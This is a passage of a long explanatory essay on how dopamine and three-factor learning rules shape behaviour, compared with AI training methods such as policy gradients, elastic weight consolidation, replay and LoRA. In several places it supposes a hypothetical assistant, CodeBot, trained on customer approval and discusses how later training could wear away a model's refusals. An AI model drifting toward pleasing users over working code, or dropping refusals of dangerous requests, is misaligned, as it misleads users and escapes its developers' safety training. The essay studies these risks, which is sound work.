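*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) suggests that dopamine sets the speed of learning. Many learning rules have the form "change = rate × error". In this account dopamine is the rate, rather than the error as is usually assumed, and something else determines the direction of the change. The researchers tracked the face and body movements of inexperienced mice as they learned that a cue came before a reward. The strength of a mouse's first dopamine responses to reward correlated with how its learned behaviour developed, but not with the growth of a signal for the cue's value. When the researchers altered dopamine by realistic amounts, several of the effects also did not fit the idea that dopamine teaches the value of a cue.

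A fourth possibility is that some dopamine has nothing to do with value. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go to one side after mostly low tones and to the other after mostly high ones. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and rewards made little difference. The response shrank as the mice learned the task, but grew again when the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise, even though the mice made the same movement.

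This pattern fits an action prediction error, which is the action taken (counted as 1) minus how strongly the situation predicted it. If a mouse already goes left after 80% of low sounds, going left gives an error of 1 − 0.8 = +0.2, whether or not water follows. Such a signal would teach an animal to repeat its past actions. When the researchers triggered extra dopamine in this region as the mice chose, the mice became more likely to make the same choice after later sounds.

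In a simulation by Greenstreet and colleagues, a learner with only the action prediction error never mastered the task, because it kept repeating its own random choices. A learner with both this error and the reward prediction error did better than one with the reward prediction error alone. The reward-based part found the right choices first, and the repetition-based part then stored them as habits. Mice showed a similar progression. Switching off cells in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but it disrupted the choices of mice that had become good at the task.

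The interpretation is not settled. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the same region responds to threats such as puffs of air. Greenstreet and colleagues saw such responses in their own mice and suggest that separate groups of dopamine cells may carry the two signals.

Dopamine cells may also help to predict more than reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025), rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, with no reward involved. Dopamine release tracked their errors in predicting the second cue. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) discusses theories in which dopamine signals how large a surprise is, but not whether it is good or bad.

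These accounts all accept that learning changes synapses, but they disagree about what the animal learns, which matters for predicting its behaviour. Suppose a lever stops delivering food, but an animal still presses it occasionally. If a reward prediction error drives the learning, each press that yields less food than expected weakens the tendency to press. If an action prediction error drives it, each press that the animal's habits did not fully predict strengthens the tendency, whether or not food arrives. Both could happen at once in different parts of the striatum. Similarly, how the hypothetical assistant CodeBot would change depends on whether its update rule rewards user approval or working code.

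### Dopamine drugs in Parkinson's disease

Treatment for Parkinson's disease provides an unplanned test of how well past behaviour predicts later behaviour when the dopamine signal changes. In patients with the disease, dopamine cells die and movement becomes slow and stiff. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, such as pramipexole and ropinirole, which activate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients then start to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively, which doctors call impulse-control disorders. Most patients have several decades of behaviour behind them by then, a much longer record than any laboratory test could provide.

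The prediction-error account suggests how an agonist could do this. The drug goes on stimulating receptors when a reward fails to arrive, so it may partly hide the fall in dopamine that would normally teach the person to expect less. Imagine a slot machine that costs 0.3 to play and pays out 1 a fifth of the time. Someone who learns equally from wins and losses comes to expect about 0.2 per play, which is less than the price. Someone who learns only a tenth as much from losses settles where the two kinds of error balance:

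0.2 × (1 − *V*) = 0.1 × 0.8 × *V*.

This gives *V* ≈ 0.71, more than three times the true average and well above the price. The one-tenth figure is invented, but even a milder imbalance would make losing bets look better than they are.

The best-known evidence comes from Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010), who studied 3,090 patients at movement disorder centres in the United States and Canada. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* reports that the researchers, who had support from a manufacturer, selected patients at random during scheduled visits and interviewed them about gambling, sex, buying and binge eating. Of the patients taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1% had a disorder involving at least one of these behaviours, compared with 6.9% of those not taking one. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the drugs would account for about 60%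 of the cases among patients taking them.

The two groups may not have been alike, because doctors chose who received an agonist. The researchers also assessed each patient only once. Later studies partly address these limitations. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found a similar difference among 470 patients in Luxembourg. Of those taking an agonist, 15.4% had impulse control problems, compared with 6.9% of the others. Age at diagnosis made little difference, and sex and other medicines made none. The researchers also followed 156 patients for two years, during which the problems became more common among agonist users.

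Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed 411 patients who had had Parkinson's disease for five years or less when the study began. MDedge reported in 2018 that about 45% developed an impulse-control disorder within five years, and that the risk rose with the dose and duration of agonist treatment. This study and Binck's used the same item from a standard Parkinson's questionnaire. The 45% is much higher than Binck and colleagues' 15.4% partly because it includes everyone affected at any point in five years, whereas theirs includes only those affected at one assessment. A single questionnaire item also identifies more people than a diagnostic interview does, so neither figure measures how many patients had problems as severe as ruinous gambling debts.

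Past behaviour would have helped somewhat in predicting who was at risk. In *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients and 179 people without the disease, 12.7% of patients had an impulse-control disorder, against 1.6% of the comparison group. The affected patients more often reported a history of such problems or an impulsive personality before the illness, though having a disorder may have changed how they remembered their past. Agonists raised the risk further, and more so at higher doses.

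### Mice that stimulate their own dopamine cells

Researchers can study compulsion by giving many similar mice the same dopamine signal, a controlled experiment they can't run on people. Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and colleagues in Geneva added a light-sensitive switch to the dopamine cells of mice and implanted an optical fibre. When a mouse pressed a lever, a laser made its dopamine cells fire. The mice learned to press for this stimulation alone. When the experimenters added a weak electric shock, 40% of the mice soon stopped pressing and 60% carried on, according to Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018).

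The split is surprising because the mice were nearly identical genetically. The same group found almost the same proportions in a later experiment, reported in 2021 in *Corticostriatal Activity Driving Compulsive Reward Seeking*. Harada, Pascoli and colleagues trained 80 mice to press one lever for a while to gain access to a second, which delivered the stimulation. They then replaced the reward with a shock on 30% of trials. Fifty of the mice, or 62.5%, carried on. These mice had pressed the first lever no more often than the other 30 before the shocks began, and they had no more of the light-sensitive switch in their dopamine cells.

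Cocaine made a smaller proportion of mice compulsive than the laser did, but it was similarly hard to predict which ones. Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, let 35 mice give themselves cocaine for 12 daily sessions, then punished every third dose. Eight carried on as before. Before the punishment began, these eight had taken no more cocaine than the others and had been no more willing to work for a dose. Pascoli and colleagues suggest that the proportion was smaller than with the laser because serotonin, which cocaine also raises, opposes the strengthening of the relevant synapses.

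The experimenters' measurements before the punishment thus failed to distinguish the two groups. The animals may have diverged later, or they may already have differed in a way that pressing a lever for a free reward did not reveal. Harada and colleagues found evidence of an earlier difference. Before any shocks, activity in the central part of the dorsal (upper) striatum peaked higher at a certain point in the trial in mice that would later persist. An average difference between groups doesn't show how many individual mice an observer could have classified correctly, but it suggests that a brain recording can reveal something that lever presses do not.

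Pascoli and colleagues found evidence that the brain also changed later, at the synapses that carry signals to the dorsal striatum from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes that is involved in decisions. After the mice had taken cocaine without any shocks, these synapses were stronger on cells with the D1 dopamine receptor but not on cells with the D2 receptor. After the punished sessions, the eight persistent mice had stronger synapses on both types of cell. In the mice that stopped, the earlier strengthening on D1 cells had disappeared.

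The researchers had to kill a mouse to measure its synapses, so they compared different animals before and after punishment. They measured 15 cocaine-using mice before punishment. If 8 in 35 mice would go on to persist, a group of 15 should contain three or four of them, and the chance that it contains none is about 2%. The lack of D2 strengthening in that group is therefore probably due to the stage of the experiment rather than an unlucky choice of mice.

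It isn't clear that dopamine produced this last change in the way it produced the first. High dopamine favours the strengthening of synapses on D1 cells, while strengthening on D2 cells is thought to need a brief fall in dopamine. Pascoli and colleagues suggest that shocks might cause such falls, as a negative prediction error would, but note that some dopamine cells become more active in response to unpleasant events.

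Early behaviour is sometimes informative. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (2026) also let mice stimulate their own dopamine cells, then punished every third stimulation. The mice again fell into two groups, but these groups had already differed during training in how they sought the stimulation. The safest conclusion is that similar behaviour before a change in conditions doesn't guarantee similar behaviour afterwards. How much warning an observer gets seems to depend on the training and what the observer measures.

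### Rewiring or a direct effect on motivation

A change in behaviour after a change in dopamine need not mean that synapses have changed, because dopamine may also affect how eager an animal is to act in the moment. A drug that made every prize more tempting could lead a cautious person to gamble without teaching them anything, and the effect would fade with the drug. A test done before the drug, like a test of an AI system at release, would still have missed the gambling, but the cause would be a change in conditions rather than learning.

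The timing of dopamine's effects helps to distinguish learning from an immediate push towards action. When Greenstreet and colleagues stimulated dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the mice were no more likely to choose the favoured side on the stimulated trial itself, but their preference for it built up over the session. The same kind of stimulation did not make mice move more, or move differently, as they explored an open arena. An immediate push towards action would have changed behaviour during the stimulation, so this experiment is good evidence of learning. However, it covers only one region and one kind of choice, and dopamine elsewhere could still affect motivation directly.

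Harada and colleagues and Pascoli and colleagues both measured synapses in brain slices a day after the last punished session, when the mice were no longer receiving laser stimulation or cocaine. The synapses from the orbitofrontal cortex were still stronger in the compulsive mice. Harada and colleagues found no such difference in two neighbouring pathways, from the medial prefrontal cortex and the motor cortex. The shocks alone don't explain the strengthening, because in the group's 2018 experiment the synapses did not change in "yoked" mice, which received shocks based on another mouse's presses.

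A difference in synapses could still be a by-product of the lever pressing, so the Geneva group altered the synapses directly. In the laser experiments, they strengthened the connection in mice that had given up, and these mice became compulsive. Weakening it before punished sessions made persistent mice less compulsive. Harada and colleagues also found that silencing the orbitofrontal cortex during the task reduced punished seeking, but this shows only that the animal needs the region at that moment. Changing the synapses beforehand provides much stronger evidence because it shows that their strength affects what the animal does later.

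Researchers cannot repeat these measurements in living patients with Parkinson's disease, so most of the evidence in patients concerns what happens when treatment stops. In Corvol's study, the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped taking agonists. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey published in 2021, found most such behaviours more common in current users than in former users. The difference is striking because doctors often withdraw the drug when these problems appear, so the former users should include many people who once had them.

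We would expect recovery after withdrawal if agonists act directly on motivation. But recovery doesn't rule out learning, because a gambler who has become sensitive to losses again could gradually unlearn the habit. A direct effect should fade about as fast as the drug leaves the body, while unlearning should take longer and depend on what the person does after withdrawal. Frequent assessments during and after withdrawal could help to separate these explanations. Without such assessments, these cases are good evidence that an altered dopamine signal can make a long record of behaviour a poor guide to later behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the patients' synapses have changed.

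## What keeps a learning brain stable, and what artificial networks lack

Many patients take dopamine agonists without developing a compulsion, and most people stay recognisable to their friends for decades even though rewards keep altering their synapses. The reward prediction error explains part of this stability, because learning stops on average once rewards match expectations. But Hebbian learning also reinforces itself. A stronger synapse makes the receiving cell more likely to fire, so the two cells are active together more often and the synapse can strengthen again. Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, compare this to the feedback when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. Something else must limit this process, and the brain seems to have several mechanisms for doing so.

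### A trial period for new changes

When a synapse strengthens, the change is often temporary at first. The synapse also acquires a synaptic tag, a chemical mark that lasts an hour or so and lets the synapse capture certain newly made proteins. If those proteins are available while the tag lasts, the change becomes durable, a process neuroscientists call consolidation. Otherwise the synapse returns to its earlier strength within hours. The tag determines whether a change that has already happened will persist, unlike the eligibility trace, which usually lasts seconds and determines whether the weight changes at all.

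Chong, Ang and Sajikumar (2025), in *Beyond boundaries*, measured this in slices of mouse hippocampus, using two separate sets of fibres that led to the same group of cells. A weak burst of 21 pulses to one set strengthened its synapses, but four hours later their response had fallen to 105% of its starting level. The response stayed at 135% when strong stimulation of the other set followed the weak burst by half an hour, but fell to 96% when it followed by three hours. Earlier experiments had found that tags last up to 90 minutes in slices and less in living animals.

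Surprisingly, strong stimulation still made the weak change last when it came as much as nine hours before the weak burst. But in behavioural experiments, an important event loses this effect if it comes two or three hours before the weak learning. Chong and colleagues suggest that slices lack chemical signals from the rest of the brain that would normally close the window sooner.

This brake lets most minor changes fade, but it doesn't select the ones worth keeping. According to *Evidence of Maintenance Tagging in the Hippocampus*, training too weak to leave a lasting memory can produce one that survives at least 24 hours if the animal has a novel experience at around the same time. Researchers found a similar effect on schoolchildren's memory of a story or a drawing. A trivial detail can therefore last because something striking happened shortly before or after it.

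Ordinary training of an artificial network includes no such trial period. An update overwrites a stored number, and the new number stays until a later update changes it, even if the example that caused the change was unimportant.

### Keeping activity within range

Nerve cells also regulate their overall activity. Zenke and Gerstner describe a classic experiment on cells in a dish that normally fired about five times a second. A change in the chemical conditions altered this rate, but the cells returned to it over the next 24 hours. They did this through synaptic scaling, in which a cell multiplies the weights of all its incoming synapses by the same factor, such as 0.78. Synapses with weights of 2 and 1 would then have weights of 1.56 and 0.78. The first is still twice as strong, so the cell keeps what it has learned about their relative importance. Firing rates also recover in living animals.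 *Input-Independent Homeostasis of Developing Thalamocortical Activity* cites experiments in which firing in the visual cortex of young animals returned to normal within days after researchers closed one eye.

Scaling may also make memories more precise. Rats that feel ill after drinking saccharin will avoid it, but for some hours they also avoid salt water, which they have never tasted. After moderate illness, this wider aversion disappears within a day. When researchers blocked scaling in the part of the cortex that handles taste, rats still avoided the salt water after 24 hours. *Cell-Type-Specific Synaptic Scaling Mechanisms Differentially Contribute to Associative Learning* models the same sequence, in which Hebbian learning first makes the memory too general and scaling then narrows it.

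However, scaling takes hours, while Hebbian changes can take seconds. Oja's rule, a standard model of learning with a built-in brake, shows why the difference matters:

d*w*/d*t* = *η*(*xy* − *wy*<sup>2</sup>).

Here *x* and *y* are the activity of the sending and receiving cells, and *w* and *η* are again the weight and the learning rate. The term *xy* is Hebbian, and the term *wy*<sup>2</sup> weakens the receiving cell's synapses when that cell is very active. Suppose there is one input, *x* is always 1, and the receiving cell's activity equals the weight. Without the *wy*<sup>2</sup> term, the weight grows at a rate of *ηw*, so the larger it gets, the faster it grows. With that term, it grows at a rate of *η*(*w* − *w*<sup>3</sup>), so it stops growing when *w* reaches 1.

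This works because the brake responds immediately. If it depended on the cell's long-term average activity, it would still be weak when the weight passed 1, and the weight would overshoot and swing back. In simulations of whole networks, a slow brake can let activity grow out of control. Zenke and Gerstner report that the brake had to act within seconds to minutes in a simulation based on measured plasticity. They think this estimate could be wrong by a factor of five or ten, but probably not a hundred, so scaling alone would be too slow. They propose that the brain also has faster brakes, such as weakening a cell's other synapses when the cell fires rapidly. The argument depends on how well the models capture real plasticity, but the gap between minutes and a day leaves room for considerable error.

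Artificial networks have a reasonable counterpart to these mechanisms. Large language models rescale the activity in their layers at every step, which helps keep it within a workable range. But stable activity doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. A person's neurons can fire at normal rates whether or not the person gambles, and a language model's activity can stay in range whether it refuses a dangerous request or complies.

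### Fast and slow learning

A brain that changed its whole store of knowledge after every surprising event would soon lose much of it. According to a long-standing theory, the hippocampus records new events quickly and reactivates them many times during rest and sleep, and the cortex learns gradually from these repetitions. This lets the cortex add new information without overwriting old knowledge.

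The cortex learns faster when new information fits what it already knows. In *Schemas and memory consolidation*, Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007) taught rats which flavour of food went with which place. With experience, the rats seemed to develop a schema, a general framework for such pairs. They could then learn new pairs in a single trial, and these memories soon stopped depending on the hippocampus. Rudy and Sutherland suggested that the result instead reflects consolidation within cells rather than a shift between brain regions. In *Does assimilation into schemas involve systems or cellular consolidation?*, Tse, Langston and colleagues replied that the passage of time was not the only factor.

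*Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* (Bhattarai and Dragoi, 2026) measured the difference in speed. Rats spent six to eight weeks learning six flavour-place pairs in an eight-arm maze, and then the researchers replaced three of the pairs. The rats did little better than chance on the new pairs in the first session, but after a rest in a sleep box they usually knew them, and they still remembered the three old pairs. New pairs took an average of 1.08 sessions to learn, compared with 16.25 during the original training. Some of this gain must come from knowing the routine, since the rats had spent much of their first ten days learning things like not returning to an arm they had already visited. But when the researchers used electrical pulses to disrupt brief bursts of hippocampal activity during the rest, the rats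 no longer learned quickly, so familiarity with the maze was not enough.

Only five rats took part in these later tests, and learning a flavour's new location is very different from changing a person's character. Still, the experiments suggest how a brain can take in new facts quickly without reorganising everything else. They also suggest that if a framework is mistaken, the brain may take in false information that fits it just as easily.

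A language model with fixed weights and a store of notes also has a slow part and a fast part, but knowledge moves from the notes into the weights only if a developer arranges it. Chan considers such memories less rich than the brain's. She points out that most current methods for continual learning work as a single step, whereas people build each new piece of knowledge on earlier ones.

### Steady behaviour from changing parts

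People seem to stay stable even though most of their synapses do not, at least in the hippocampus. Rais and Wiegert (2026), in *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus*, followed 929 spines in five awake mice, imaging them every four days for 16 days. They found that 19.7% were present throughout, 45.6% appeared and then disappeared, and the rest either formed and stayed or were there at the start and disappeared.

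The researchers also used light to activate cells that send signals to these spines. Most of the spines that responded did so in only one session, yet the total response of each branch stayed about the same. A branch can therefore receive steady input even though the synapses supplying it keep changing. Spines that responded were larger on average and lasted longer, which suggests that strong connections are harder to lose. The experiment didn't follow a particular memory, so it doesn't show that the lasting spines store what an animal knows.

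Patterns of activity also change. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, recorded more than 110,000 cells as six mice went round a figure-of-eight maze over 47 days. The correlation between activity patterns at the same point in the maze, which would be 1 for a perfect match, fell from 0.47 between neighbouring sessions to 0.12 between the most distant ones. The mice's movements didn't explain the decline. The researchers moved the reward to the other side of the maze after the tenth session, but the patterns changed at about the same rate everywhere, so the move is unlikely to be the main cause.

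Such shifts occur even after an animal has learned a task. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes an earlier experiment by Driscoll and colleagues in which cells in the parietal cortex gradually changed the places they responded to, although the mice already performed almost perfectly.

The relations between places stayed much the same in Peters and colleagues' data, as if the whole pattern had rotated, which is one clue to how behaviour survives. But a rotation is a problem for any cell that reads the pattern. Suppose two cells represent a place with activity levels of (1, 0), and a third cell reads them through synapses with weights of (1, 0). Its input is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. If the pattern rotates to (0, 1), the input falls to 0 unless the weights change to (0, 1) too. So either the cells that read the pattern keep adjusting their weights, or the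 shifts mostly avoid the features those cells use.

Some shifts in neural activity may not come from rewiring. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* reviews several theories in which continuing plasticity causes the shifts. In the model in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, however, changes in how easily cells fire produce similar shifts while the synaptic weights stay fixed. On either account, someone who inspected single cells twice, a month apart, could easily conclude that a mouse had forgotten a maze it still knew.

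### Innate drives as an anchor

The mechanisms described so far limit how learning proceeds, but a person's character also depends on what the brain rewards. Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposes that the circuits responsible for innate drives are largely separate from those that do most of the learning. According to an essay in Asterisk on his theory, the "learning subsystem" includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains rules that evolution has mostly fixed, and it supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem. The steering subsystem has some plasticity, but much less than the learning subsystem.

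If this is right, decades of experience can change what someone knows and does while food, warmth and company remain rewarding. It is hard to explain how fixed circuits could respond to something like embarrassment in front of an admired colleague, since evolution could not have wired in the concept of a colleague. Byrnes proposes a set of learned circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular innate reaction from whatever the cortex is representing, so a learned idea can come to trigger an innate response.

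In support of the theory, the essay notes that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. It also cites other researchers' work identifying circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and motivate the animal to seek company. But a region with many cell types could also learn a great deal, and a circuit for loneliness could itself change with experience. The essay is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". The broad claim that some drives are innate and persistent is much safer than the claim about Thought Assessors.

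Even if innate drives were fixed, the reward signal could still change considerably. Young songbirds memorise an older bird's song, and their dopamine cells then respond to how closely the young bird's own notes match it. What counts as success therefore depends on the song the bird learned. In Parkinson's disease, dopamine agonists can apparently distort the dopamine signal without changing the patient's innate drives.

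Language models have no comparable division. Writing about CodeBot for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez points out that later learning would change the same weights that make a model refuse harmful requests, with "no firewall" between weights for safety and weights for ability. A developer could keep the scoring procedure fixed and out of the model's reach, which would be a little like a steering subsystem. CodeBot's developer instead let customers' reactions provide the reward.

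### Forgetting, and failing to learn

An artificial network that learns one task and then another often loses the ability to do the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. This can happen even when the network has enough capacity for both. The training algorithm changes whichever weights reduce errors on the new examples, and if the old examples are absent, the calculation doesn't include errors on the old task.

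In *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks*, Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2025) note that researchers rarely report catastrophic forgetting, where new learning erases old, in healthy people. We do forget, and learning a new sport can interfere with the movements of a similar one, but learning Spanish doesn't normally erase the ability to do arithmetic. The paper's closest parallels come from people with amnesia, in whom overlapping information can disrupt existing memories.

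Networks can also fail in the opposite way, by gradually losing the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues gave networks a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. The networks got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a simple linear model. The researchers could prevent this decline by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. In slides from 2026, Chan still lists loss of plasticity among the main challenges and adds that people have it too.

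A network that stops learning would at least stay closer to the version that testers saw. But no company would want an assistant that learns more slowly each month, so developers have good reason to fix the problem. If they succeed, the system can keep changing for longer, which makes protecting its old behaviour more important.

### Protecting what a network already does

One way to protect old behaviour is to make important weights harder to change. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

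*L*(*θ*) = *L*<sub>new</sub>(*θ*) + (*λ*/2) Σ<sub>i</sub> *F*<sub>i</sub>(*θ*<sub>i</sub> − *θ*<sub>i</sub><sup>old</sup>)<sup>2</sup>.

*L*<sub>new</sub> is the error on the new task, *θ*<sub>i</sub> is a weight, and *θ*<sub>i</sub><sup>old</sup> is its value after the old task. *F*<sub>i</sub> estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and *λ* sets the overall strength of the protection. Suppose a weight is 1 after the old task, and the error on the new task is *θ*<sup>2</sup>/2, which is lowest when the weight is 0. Training will settle the weight at *λF*/(1 + *λF*). The weight falls only to 0.9 if *λF* is 9, but to about 0.09 if *λF* is 0.1.

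This resembles the greater persistence of large spines, but a developer has to choose the old task used to calculate *F*. If the developer measures importance on programming problems, the penalty may leave the weights that produce polite refusals almost unprotected. Mei and colleagues add that such methods have done very well at classifying images, but their wider usefulness remains largely unexplored.

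Replay mixes examples from earlier training with the new ones, so damage to old abilities shows up as an error and the algorithm corrects it. The idea was partly inspired by the hippocampus, and according to the Asterisk essay, DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing system used a version of it. Replay requires access to suitable old data and protects only the behaviour those data exercise.

Developers can also freeze the original weights and train a small added module. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the module consists of two thin matrices, and the model adds their product to a large matrix of existing weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 module has 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the nearly 17 million in the full matrix. Removing the module restores the original model exactly, but even a small module can change the model's answers considerably while it is in place.

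Jessy Lin and colleagues' *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) compared three ways of teaching new facts to a language model much smaller than today's commercial ones. The model learned the new facts equally well with each method. Its score on a separate set of factual questions fell by 89% when training changed all the weights and by 71% with LoRA, which trains a small added module. The score fell by 11% when training changed only the entries in a special memory layer that the new facts used heavily and older material used little. The choice of method can therefore greatly affect how much a model forgets, and training only a small module doesn't guarantee that it keeps what it knew. But these scores measure factual recall, and a method that preserves facts might not preserve refusals.

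Chan is more optimistic about large models. She considers catastrophic forgetting "less of an issue now", because large models have more capacity and less interference between tasks, and because developers can use LoRA and replay. In her slides, she also raises the possibility that networks already learn in layers, with some "inner beliefs" harder to change than others. In support, she cites work suggesting that further training often leaves existing circuits in place and adds a shallow "wrapper" around them.

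Safety training usually comes near the end of a model's development, so it may be part of the wrapper, and Chan acknowledges that even harmless further training can weaken it. A model could keep nearly all its knowledge of chemistry but stop refusing to share the dangerous parts. Large models' resistance to forgetting would then protect dangerous abilities better than safe behaviour.

Chan suggests that engineers could draw on the brain and adapt methods such as elastic weight consolidation and replay to keep a core of values fixed. The evidence doesn't rule this out. But she also asks in her slides how to ensure that the protected beliefs are the right ones, and studying the brain doesn't settle that, since people can hold on to bad habits as firmly as good ones. People's stability depends on specific mechanisms that evolved, and a network doesn't acquire them just by learning continually.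 Until developers have built equivalent mechanisms and measured what they preserve, people's stability is no reason to expect the same of an AI system.

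## Which AI learning rules resemble the three-factor rule

In the brain's three-factor rule, activity marks a synapse and a later signal turns the mark into a lasting change. AI developers use a rule of almost the same form when they train systems by reward, normally before release. Some newer designs change while running, but reward seldom controls what they change.

### The policy-gradient rule

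Policy-gradient methods train a system by reward. They adjust its policy, meaning its probability of taking each possible action, in the direction that should raise the average reward. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out the simplest version:

Δ*w*<sub>ij</sub> = *η* (*r* − *b*) *e*<sub>ij</sub>.

Here Δ*w*<sub>ij</sub> is the change in the weight from unit *j* to unit *i*, *η* is the learning rate, *r* is the reward, and *b* is a baseline, often a running average of past rewards. The last term is the eligibility. For a unit that either acts (*y*<sub>i</sub> = 1) or doesn't (*y*<sub>i</sub> = 0), it is

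*e*<sub>ij</sub> = (*y*<sub>i</sub> − *p*<sub>i</sub>) *x*<sub>j</sub>,

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the unit's probability of acting and *x*<sub>j</sub> is its input.

Suppose a unit with an input of 1 has a 0.5 probability of acting. It acts, and the reward is 1 above the baseline. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.05. If the weight started at zero, the unit's chance of acting on the same input rises from 50% to about 51.2%. If the unit had stayed idle and received the same reward, the eligibility would have been −0.5 and the weight would have fallen by 0.05, making the unit more likely to stay idle again.

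The three factors are the input, the unit's response, and the reward minus the baseline. Every unit receives the same reward signal, much as dopamine reaches many synapses at once. Gerstner and colleagues interpret policy-gradient rules as three-factor rules, with the reward minus the expected reward as the third factor.

In the brain's rule as Gerstner and colleagues write it, a synapse gets an eligibility trace when both cells are active. In Williams's rule, eligibility depends instead on how far the unit's response (*y*) differed from its probability of acting (*p*). If a unit acts with probability 0.8 and does act, *y* − *p* is only 0.2. The action prediction error that may explain dopamine in the tail of the striatum is calculated the same way. But Williams multiplies this difference by a reward signal, whereas in the striatum it seems to serve as the teaching signal by itself.

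The baseline makes learning steadier without changing its average direction. Suppose acting earns 1, staying idle earns 0.8, and the unit does each half the time. With a baseline of 0, the weight rises by 0.05 after each action and falls by 0.04 after each idle trial, an average gain of 0.005. With a baseline of 0.9, the weight rises by 0.005 in both cases, so the average gain is the same without the swings. Williams proved that the average change never points away from higher expected reward, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the action just taken. He reported that a good baseline can greatly speed up learning in practice.

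When the reward comes only at the end of a series of actions, Williams's rule adds up the eligibilities along the way and multiplies the total by the reward. The total doesn't fade, so early actions count as much as late ones. In the example of the baby reaching for a bottle, the two failed attempts would get as much credit as the successful one. Williams found this version especially slow. Even in a simple task with two actions, one version of the rule can settle permanently on the worse action.

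### A shared signal or a separate one for each unit

The rule is slow partly because a unit gets no information about how its output affects the rest of the network. The rule can only estimate that effect by correlating the unit's random variations with reward over many trials. Backpropagation, the standard way of training large networks, instead calculates each unit's effect from the network's connections.

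Suppose two hidden units, A and B, feed an output through weights of 2 and −1, and the output is 0.5 too low. Backpropagation sends A a signal of 2 × 0.5 = 1 and B a signal of −1 × 0.5 = −0.5, because A should become more active and B, which lowers the output, should become less active. A broadcast signal would be 0.5 for both units. If both then strengthened their active inputs, B's change would make the error worse.

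Gerstner and colleagues therefore exclude backpropagation in general from the rules that use a shared signal. They include it in a broader family, in which the third factor *M*<sup>3rd</sup> becomes *M*<sub>i</sub><sup>3rd</sup>, with a separate value for each cell *i*. To calculate those values, a brain would need a well-tuned feedback circuit from the output back to earlier layers. Dopamine cells branch too widely to provide one. Dopamine signals do differ between parts of the striatum, but a few regional signals are still very different from a separate error for every cell.

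Some methods fall in between. Gerstner and colleagues describe networks that send errors back through fixed, random weights and still learn in a way similar to backpropagation. *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation* (2026) starts from the error a network is supposed to reduce and derives a three-factor rule with a broadcast signal. Neuroscientists usually assume the third factor rather than derive it. In the experiments on convolutional networks, which are often used for images, the researchers added further terms to the rule, so those results don't show what the broadcast signal could achieve alone.

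Large language models combine the two approaches. Williams had already shown how to do this for a network that makes a random choice only at its output. The reward rule applies to the choice, and backpropagation calculates how much each weight inside the network contributed to it. A language model has this structure because it calculates a probability for each possible next word and then uses those probabilities to pick one at random. Common methods of training language models by reward build on this idea.

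A single number based on reward can scale the changes to billions of weights, which resembles the role of dopamine. But the eligibility of each weight comes from a calculation through the whole network, whereas a synapse can be affected only by the activity of the two cells it connects and the chemicals that reach it. The computer can also store everything the model wrote until the reward arrives, so it doesn't need a trace that fades within seconds.

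The biggest difference for testing is when the learning happens, since developers normally apply the reward rule only during training. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes language models as "largely static after their initial deployment phase". A tester therefore can't determine whether a model will keep learning after release just from knowing that it learned by a dopamine-like rule.

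### Networks that control their own plasticity

Spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses like nerve cells, can use the biological rule almost unchanged. Gerstner and colleagues cite several such models that learn from reward. The weights can change after each action, with no separate training phase. These models are meant mainly to explain how brains might learn. Gerstner and colleagues noted in 2018 that nobody had yet translated theories of learning from surprise into spiking networks.

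Simpler networks can also learn after every action. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) examines a rule that multiplies the reward by the activity of the sending and receiving units. It warns that this rule can be unstable without further constraints, as we would expect because Hebbian learning reinforces itself. It also studies a version with the decay term from Oja's rule, which limits the growth of connections, and another with a sliding threshold between strengthening and weakening them.

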